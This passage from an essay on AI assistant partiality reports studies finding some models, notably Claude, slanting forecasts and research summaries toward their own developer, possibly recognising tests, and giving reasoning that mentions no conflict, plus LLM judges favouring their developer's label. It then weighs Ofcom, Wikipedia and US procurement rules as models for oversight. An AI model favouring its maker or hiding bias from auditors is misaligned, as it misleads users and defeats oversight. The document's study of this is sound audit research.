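At all four companies whose models showed partiality, the newest model was the least partial. Either the models are improving or they are getting better at recognising tests. Finke and Casper can't say why the partiality exists. A company may have trained its model to be partial, deliberately or by accident, or a model may have come to protect its developer's reputation without anyone intending it. They also found differences between companies' models, but a difference alone doesn't show which account of a scandal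 was accurate.

One question close to AI policy was whether a story was a reason to regulate the company it described more. The researchers told the model to commit to one answer. After reading about OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly taken its data, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied that this was not a valid reason for regulation and added that OpenAI itself faced lawsuits over data. The researchers chose this reply because it was unusually favourable to DeepSeek, so it doesn't show how often such replies occur.

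In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) used the simpler method of changing one name and checking whether the answer changed. In one test, a user thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic. In another, the user showed the model a critical tweet that tagged one company, and asked how likely it was that language models would lead to human-level AI at any company. The tag should have made no difference, but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were more optimistic when the tagged company was Anthropic. OpenAI's models showed no bias towards OpenAI in either test, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

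Disclosure didn't solve the problem. On the investment question, Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely said the conflict had affected the estimate. On the tweet, its summarised reasoning usually didn't mention a conflict. An auditor who looks for bias by reading a model's reasoning could therefore miss it.

These results don't rank the models reliably, because Betley and colleagues developed most of the tests on Claude and expect them to make Claude look worse than its rivals. The results also conflict with the study of news stories about OpenAI, which found partiality in OpenAI's models that these tests did not. A developer that runs only one kind of test may therefore miss partiality that another kind would detect.

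### Does the judge share the bias?

Models judged the answers in most of these experiments because having experts read tens of thousands of replies would be too expensive. But a model may favour its own developer. Betley and colleagues tested this by asking coding agents to grade a set of answers that were all written by one model but labelled as coming from different models. Anthropic's Claude Code gave higher marks to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled GPT-4o, while OpenAI's Codex favoured the GPT-4o label on one of two datasets. Instructing the agents to be fair removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

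Finke and Casper looked for the same favouritism in their judges and found none, probably because they hadn't told the judges which model wrote each reply. Removing model names is an easy precaution for any audit.

It does nothing about a judge that makes many mistakes, though. Suppose a judge correctly flags a share *h* of biased answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of neutral ones. If a share *p* of an assistant's answers is biased, the judge will flag *hp* + *f*(1 − *p*) of them. The measured difference between two assistants is therefore the true difference multiplied by (*h* − *f*). In the 2024 experiments, the models correctly labelled 63% of biased sentences and wrongly flagged 47% of neutral ones, so *h* − *f* was 0.16. If 40% of one assistant's answers were biased and 20% of another's, an audit using such a judge would show a gap of about 3 points instead of 20. Rating more answers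 would reduce the random error but not correct this underestimate.

Current judges are probably much better, but an average accuracy can still hide a shared bias. A judge that flags 90% of answers slanted against AI companies but only 40% of those slanted in their favour could do well on a general test and still approve most of the slanted answers that a developer would want approved. Removing names wouldn't help, because the judge shares the answer's slant, whoever wrote it.

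A panel of models doesn't guarantee independence either, because four judges from four companies may have learned from much the same text. An auditor can check for this by having people on both sides of an issue label a sample, then calculating *h* separately for answers that lean each way. None of the human checks in these experiments was designed to do that.

### Tone, selection and questions about AI

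| Study | Was tone measured separately? | Was the choice of views checked? | Questions about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Yes, in single sentences | No | No separate result |
| Sun and colleagues | Yes, in single sentences | No | No separate result |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | No, one rating covers both | Not against sources | One training topic, with no separate result |
| Vlahos and colleagues | No, one rating covers both | Not against sources | None |
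| Finke and Casper | Yes, but the main result averages it in | Partly, through scores for content and completeness | Company scandals, with one question on regulation |
| Betley and colleagues | No | Partly, in one test | Forecasts and investment |

Finke and Casper had the most useful scoring system for testing neutrality. Their judges gave each reply separate marks for language, content and completeness, and the main result is the average of the three. Publishing the three marks separately would show whether a biased model praises its developer or leaves out the worst part of the story.

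One test by Betley and colleagues comes closer to measuring selection. The user had an interesting job, had received a better-paid but duller offer, and asked for research on how much an interesting job matters. Claude models presented the research as more supportive of leaving when the offer came from Anthropic than when the user already worked there. Claude Fable 5 also cited one well-known study more or less often depending on which company was involved, a difference that a reader might not detect by checking each citation.

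None of these studies included an equivalent test on AI law, but one wouldn't be difficult to run. For the invented AI Testing Bill, supporters and opponents could use published sources to agree on five important arguments for each side before seeing any answers, and record how widely each argument is held. An auditor would then count how many of the ten each reply includes and score the wording separately. A reply that calmly gave five arguments against the bill and one in favour would get a good score for wording but a poor one for its choice of arguments.

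The auditor could then ask again, telling the model in half the conversations that its developer supports the bill and in the other half that the developer opposes it. The model's description of the developer's position should change, but the other arguments should stay the same. If an argument disappears whenever it is inconvenient to the developer, the test has found a bias that checking tone would not reveal.

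## Complaints, corrections and outside judges

A developer whose tests reveal a slant in its assistant can still decide that the slant doesn't matter. Viewers of a British broadcaster can complain to Ofcom, which can overrule the broadcaster's judgment. Wikipedia has no regulator, but any editor can challenge an article in public. Users of an AI assistant can usually press a thumbs-down button, but they seldom learn what happened to their feedback.

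### From a viewer's complaint to a penalty

Someone who thinks a commercial channel's programme was one-sided can complain to the channel or go straight to Ofcom. A BBC viewer has to start with the BBC, under a procedure called "BBC First". The BBC's complaints staff reply, and reply again if the viewer objects. Its Executive Complaints Unit then considers the case, and only after that can the viewer normally go to Ofcom. The procedure gives editors a chance to fix a mistake quickly, but a viewer has to be persistent to get an outside opinion.

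Ofcom first assesses whether a complaint raises a possible breach, and rejects most complaints at this stage. If it investigates, it studies the recording, asks the broadcaster for its defence and publishes a decision with reasons. Television channels must keep recordings for 60 days. Often Ofcom takes no further action. When it ruled against five GB News programmes in March 2024, it was "deeply concerned" about the channel's use of politicians but imposed no penalty, according to The Desk's *No punishment for GB News after violating Ofcom rules*. After the court case that followed, none of the five findings still stood.

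For serious, deliberate, reckless or repeated breaches, Ofcom can order a channel to broadcast a correction or a statement of Ofcom's findings. It can also fine a commercial channel up to £250,000 or 5% of its revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases revoke its licence. Ofcom can fine the BBC up to £250,000, but the BBC has no licence to revoke.

Under Rule 5.2 of the Code, broadcasters should normally acknowledge significant mistakes in news and correct them on air quickly, at a suitable time of day, even if nobody has complained. But the broadcaster must first accept that it made a mistake, which the BBC took a year to do over the *Panorama* edit. The rule also refers only to news, so it arguably didn't cover *Panorama*, a current affairs programme.

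People complain about what annoys them, so a system that relies on complaints can miss faults they don't notice. Ofcom opened two investigations of GB News in August 2026 after 15,000 complaints about anti-LGBT remarks (Barber, 2026, *GB News under investigation by Ofcom over pride and paedophilia remarks*). Viewers couldn't see the *Panorama* edit, and few complained about it until the *Telegraph* published the leaked memo.

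### One programme, 34 months

GB News broadcast its question-and-answer programme with Rishi Sunak on 12 February 2024, and more than 500 people complained. Ofcom found a breach on 20 May. According to IRIS Merlin, a European legal database, some of the audience's questions were challenging, but the audience mostly couldn't challenge Sunak's answers and the presenter offered no counterarguments. Ofcom announced a £100,000 fine on 31 October, and its *Decision* (2024) cited the "seriousness and repeated nature" of the breaches. By then voters had removed Sunak's government. Ofcom held off enforcing the penalty while GB News went to court, and the judgment came on 4 December 2026, almost 34 months after the broadcast.

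GB News argued that the programme was the first of a series, and that Labour had put its own appearance on hold once Ofcom announced an investigation. This argument has some merit, since the investigation may have deterred the guest who would have supplied the balance. Mrs Justice Collins Rice thought the channel should have made other arrangements. "There was no plan B," she said, according to RadioToday. The London Economic's *Cough up! High Court tells GB News to pay £100,000 fine* (2026) quotes the court's summary, which refers to the public's "legal rights to impartial broadcasting".

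Stanley fairly takes the case as an example of how legal process can delay effective regulation. But in 2025 the same judge had stopped Ofcom from misapplying its own rule on politicians, as Wilkins (2025) describes in *High Court overturns Ofcom's decisions on breach of due impartiality rules*. A regulator that nobody could take to court would be faster and more dangerous. The delay would matter more for an assistant, because a developer may replace its model several times in 34 months, so a final ruling could concern a system that no one uses any more.

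The £100,000 fine was also small, about a tenth of one per cent of what GB News's two main backers have lost on the channel. Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of *The Guardian*, puts those losses at well over £100 million in *GB News seems to have become Reform TV* (2026).

### The argument over Ofcom's leniency

In May 2026 Ian Cheshire, then the government's choice to chair Ofcom, called concerns about GB News's impartiality an immediate priority, according to *Government's choice for Ofcom chair raises concerns over GB News impartiality* (Olsson, 2026). On 20 October he appeared before the Commons committee that oversees Ofcom. Rupa Huq told him that the public thought Ofcom was not applying the rules enough, and mentioned criticism from Stewart Purvis, a former executive at Ofcom and the news company ITN. Cheshire replied that he would encourage Purvis and Rusbridger to "set up a left-wing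 version of GB News".

Barnett, who advises Parliament on broadcasting, wrote in November that this reply amounted to an admission that GB News is a right-wing channel. He was more worried that Ofcom's chair seemed not to understand the law, which requires due impartiality from each service. Cheshire may have been joking, but if taken seriously, his suggestion would replace impartiality within a channel with competition between partisan ones. Somebody could propose the same for assistants, with one company's model leaning left and another's leaning right, but this would help only people who consult both.

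Barnett says Ofcom's leaders have two main defences. The first is that Ofcom must also protect freedom of expression, which Cheshire called "a balancing act". Barnett replies that European human rights law allows restrictions that are necessary in a democratic society, and that the High Court accepted this for due impartiality in the 2020 case about RT.

The second defence is that politicians may present current affairs programmes, though not news. Barnett calls this distinction an invention of the regulator. *Former Ofcom Standards Chief Condemns Watchdog's 'Two Tier' Approach to GB News* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that Chris Banatvala, who wrote the Broadcasting Code as Ofcom's first director of standards, also considers the distinction false. Banatvala and Purvis analysed a week of GB News's evening programmes and found that 39 of the 42 subjects were news events of the day.

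Barnett overstates the point slightly, because the High Court relied on the distinction in 2025. But the distinction matters mainly for who may present a programme. The duty of due impartiality on matters of controversy or current policy covers programmes of every kind, and Ofcom has just won a case about a programme that wasn't a news bulletin. Ofcom could therefore act against one-sided current affairs programmes without abandoning the distinction.

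People still dispute how one-sided the channel is. Rusbridger had 20 journalists review 15 hours of its peak-time programmes, with two reviewers for each programme. They reported many breaches of impartiality and heavy use of politicians and supporters from Reform UK, which Nigel Farage leads. Using two reviewers is better than using one, but Rusbridger is a critic of the channel, and the reviewers knew which channel they were watching.

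The committee also caught an error in what Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, had told MPs. She had said that Ofcom had investigated one of two GB News programmes about an interview with President Trump, but it had only made an initial assessment. A complaint about the other programme arrived on 11 December 2025, and Ofcom initially mistook it for a complaint about the first programme. Ofcom opened an investigation on 24 April 2026, more than four months later, although it aims to assess complaints within 15 working days. Dawes had called the response "pretty quick". The committee's chair set out these dates in a letter, *Work of Ofcom evidence session* (House of Commons, 2026), and asked for an explanation.

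Complainants can take Ofcom to court as well. On 5 November the campaign group Good Law Project announced in *WIN* (2026) that a judge had let it challenge Ofcom's refusal to investigate programmes on TalkTV, on grounds that included due impartiality. Broadcasters, viewers and MPs can therefore all use Ofcom's published rules and decisions to hold it to account.

### How Wikipedia's editors settle a dispute

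Suppose a Wikipedia article describes an AI company as "widely regarded as the most responsible developer". One editor may delete the phrase and another may restore it. They should then stop editing the phrase and discuss it on the article's talk page, which anyone can read. If they can't agree, either of them can post on the neutral point of view noticeboard, where uninvolved editors give their opinions. They can also open a request for comment, a wider discussion that usually lasts about a month. An uninvolved editor can then sum up the result, giving more weight to arguments based on policy than to the number of people on each side.

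Wikipedia administrators can lock a page or block editors who keep undoing each other's work. An elected Arbitration Committee deals with bad conduct, but only the editors who take part decide what an article should say.

A Wikipedia article's edit history preserves nearly every version, with the time of each change and the account that made it. A reader can find out who added "widely regarded", what reason they gave and how long the phrase stayed up. Viewers can't trace a programme's wording this way because broadcasters don't publish their drafts, though Ofcom does publish its decisions.

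A dispute in November 2025 showed how independent this process is. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, wrote on the talk page of the article "Gaza genocide" that the article stated a contested claim in Wikipedia's own voice. Many editors disagreed, citing scholars and United Nations investigators who had reached the same conclusion as the article. Wales had no power as co-founder to settle the matter, whereas an AI company's founder can tell the staff to change the model.

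The same openness has drawbacks. The result depends on who turns up and how long they can keep arguing, which favours people with strong feelings and spare time. Openness also puts editors at risk. In August 2025 two Republican members of the US House of Representatives opened an inquiry into organised bias on Wikipedia and asked the Wikimedia Foundation for data that could identify certain editors. Most editors use pseudonyms, and some could face danger at home if a government learned their names.

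### Complaining about a private reply

Everyone who complained about the Sunak programme had watched the same broadcast. But a complaint about an assistant concerns a conversation that only one user and the developer can see, and another user who asks the same question may get a different answer.

Suppose a user complains that a reply about an AI law gave only the developer's side. An investigator asks the same question 20 times and gets 20 balanced replies. If the fault occurs in 2% of replies, the investigator will miss it about two times in three, since 0.98²⁰ is about 0.67. The investigator needs about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

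The attempts also have to match the original conditions, so the developer would need to keep the model version, any hidden instructions, the user's stored memories and the web pages the assistant read. With the user's consent, a complaint form could attach these automatically. Deleting them after a fixed period, as broadcasters may do with recordings, would limit the privacy risk.

Correcting errors is even harder, because a fix to the model reaches only people who ask again. Suppose an assistant tells 40,000 people that no court has ruled against an AI company over copyright, when one has, and the developer fixes the model nine days later. If 5% of those people ask again, 2,000 get the right answer and 38,000 are left with the wrong one. Some will already have repeated it in essays or work emails.

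A developer could correct mistakes more effectively than a broadcaster, which doesn't know who saw an error and can only broadcast a correction that those viewers may miss. The developer knows which accounts received many of the bad replies and could put a notice in each affected conversation. Software could find these conversations without an employee reading them. The notice wouldn't reach people who had deleted their conversations or used another company's chatbot built on the same model, so the developer should publish the correction as well. The notice should state what was wrong, because "We have improved our answers about copyright" promotes the product without identifying the error.

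A version of Rule 5.2 would suit factual mistakes like this one. A slanted answer is harder to correct because it may contain no false sentences. At most, a notice could include the important view missing from the earlier answer, with an acknowledgment that it was left out.

### The developer as judge

It makes sense for complaints to go first to the developer, which has the records, understands the model and can repair it. BBC First has the same advantage for complaints about broadcasts. Someone who was given a wrong date wants it corrected, and that doesn't require a tribunal.

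The developer decides whether complaints reflect isolated mistakes or a pattern, and each user sees only their own conversation. If 300 people separately report that the assistant plays down the company's accidents, the company can reply to each of them without mentioning the others. A viewer dissatisfied with the BBC's response can at least take the complaint to Ofcom. A developer that wants users to trust its process should publish how many complaints it receives about answers in which it has a stake, and how many it upholds.

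### An independent auditor

An auditor with access to the model could run thousands of tests, compare companies and look for patterns that no user could notice. It could also check a sample of rejected complaints. If it published its questions and methods afterwards, others could repeat the work.

The usual objection to outside audits is that a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can replace a strict one with a lenient one, and the auditor knows it. A developer can also learn a fixed set of questions and train its model to pass. An outside body could therefore appoint the auditor for a fixed term, with a fee that doesn't depend on the findings, and the auditor could change its questions for each audit. If language models mark the answers, people also need to check the marking, since those models may share the bias of the model being audited.

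An auditor can count omitted arguments well enough but has no special authority to decide that a view held by a fifth of the public deserves three sentences instead of one.

### A public panel

Ordinary people have a better claim to judge that sort of question. A developer, or preferably someone else, could choose a panel by lot, as courts choose juries, and ask its members whether answers about AI law treat their own side fairly. Few members would have money at stake, and they might spot condescension that specialists no longer notice.

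An answer should need approval from a majority within each group of panellists, not just a majority of the whole panel. Suppose 70 of 100 panellists support a law and 30 oppose it. If every supporter approves of an answer and every opponent rejects it, the answer passes a simple majority vote with 70%, although everyone on one side thinks it unfair. Community Notes, the system on X that adds context to posts, uses a similar principle, relying on agreement between people who usually disagree.

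Panels have limits that better voting rules can't remove. Members may favor smooth writing, as the public did when comparing GPT-4's rewrites with those of Wikipedia's editors. They can't tell whether an answer misreports a study unless they see the study. Either group could also veto a fact it dislikes. And a panel of 150 people has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so it would detect only a strong lean.

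### A state regulator

Only the state can force a developer to hand over records. Ofcom's inquiry into Grok and sexualised images is an example. Cheshire told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that "until we got into the investigation, we did not know" what Grok had done. A regulator can also fine a company that ignores its findings, and courts can review the regulator's decisions.

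Ofcom's record with GB News suggests that a state regulator would often be slow. It might also choose easy cases to avoid facing a rich company's lawyers. The more serious objection is that it would decide what millions of people may read about politics. Broadcasting law has long accepted some of this control over television, where it covers the programmes of a limited number of channels. Regulating assistants would extend it to answers to private questions, including questions about the government.

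The government is also a party to arguments about AI law. It writes the law, buys AI products and may be suing the companies that make them. A developer afraid of losing government contracts could train its assistant to describe the government's AI policy favorably and still claim that the assistant is neutral.

### The American rules on "unbiased" AI

The United States has partly given the government this role, though only for the AI it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means models should be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means they should be nonpartisan, and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

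Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, turned these principles into instructions in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. New contracts must address the principles, and an agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Staff must have a way to report bad outputs. Vendors must supply basic documents about the model, and an agency can ask for more, such as hidden instructions or results from bias tests that use matched pairs of political questions.

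The instructions exempt national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply them there too. They expire in December 2027 unless his office extends them.

The rules are in force, but agencies have worded them differently. The Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance in May. On 20 October, the Pentagon told its purchasing officials that compliance was mandatory and gave them model contract language, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

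The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, wrote a softer contract clause of its own. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to an earlier draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns*). The final version mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause took effect on 19 October as a temporary departure from GSA's normal regulations, and formal rulemaking will follow.

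GSA relaxed the contractor's duty but kept broad discretion for the government. Officials may test a model for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor they choose, and may suspend its use at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. A vendor that can't tell what counts as ideological content has good reason to avoid anything the current administration might dislike.

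The order itself gives a strong hint, because its neutrality principle, as Harper quotes it, forbids models to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion programmes). Vought's version of the principle omits the example, but vendors have seen it in the order. Another president could replace DEI with a different dogma without changing the rest of the wording.

Defenders of these rules can point out that any customer may decide what to buy, and that the rules don't apply to what the public reads. An agency that uses a model to summarise evidence surely needs an accurate one. These points are reasonable, but a company may not want to pay to train one model for the government and another for everybody else, so the government's preferences could reach the public through the shared model.

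The rules also do little about a developer's own interests. An assistant that always favoured its developer's position on copyright might break the truth-seeking principle if it got the facts wrong, but few people would call the slant an ideology. An agency may also ask vendors about changes they made to satisfy a foreign government's regulations, so a developer that adapted its assistant to a British impartiality rule might have to declare this to an American official looking for bias.

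### Enforcing the procedure, not the answer

Vought's list of documents contains a more promising idea than his definition of neutrality. An official can demand the results of matched-question tests without saying what the right answer to any question is. A law for assistants could similarly require developers to keep records of complaints, send corrections to people their assistants misled and allow audits by someone they didn't choose, while leaving others to decide what a fair answer contains.

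A user would first complain to the developer. If the reply didn't satisfy the user, the auditor would examine the case. If the dispute was about how much space a view deserved, the auditor would ask a panel of supporters and opponents before publishing its finding. The developer could reject the finding but would have to do so publicly and give reasons. The regulator could fine the developer for destroying the records or refusing the auditor access, but not for the wording of a paragraph about AI law.

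This would leave some slanted answers uncorrected, because a developer willing to accept criticism could publish its reasons and leave the answers unchanged. A regulator with power over the wording could require a correction, but a government could use the same power to change answers just because they were inconvenient to it.
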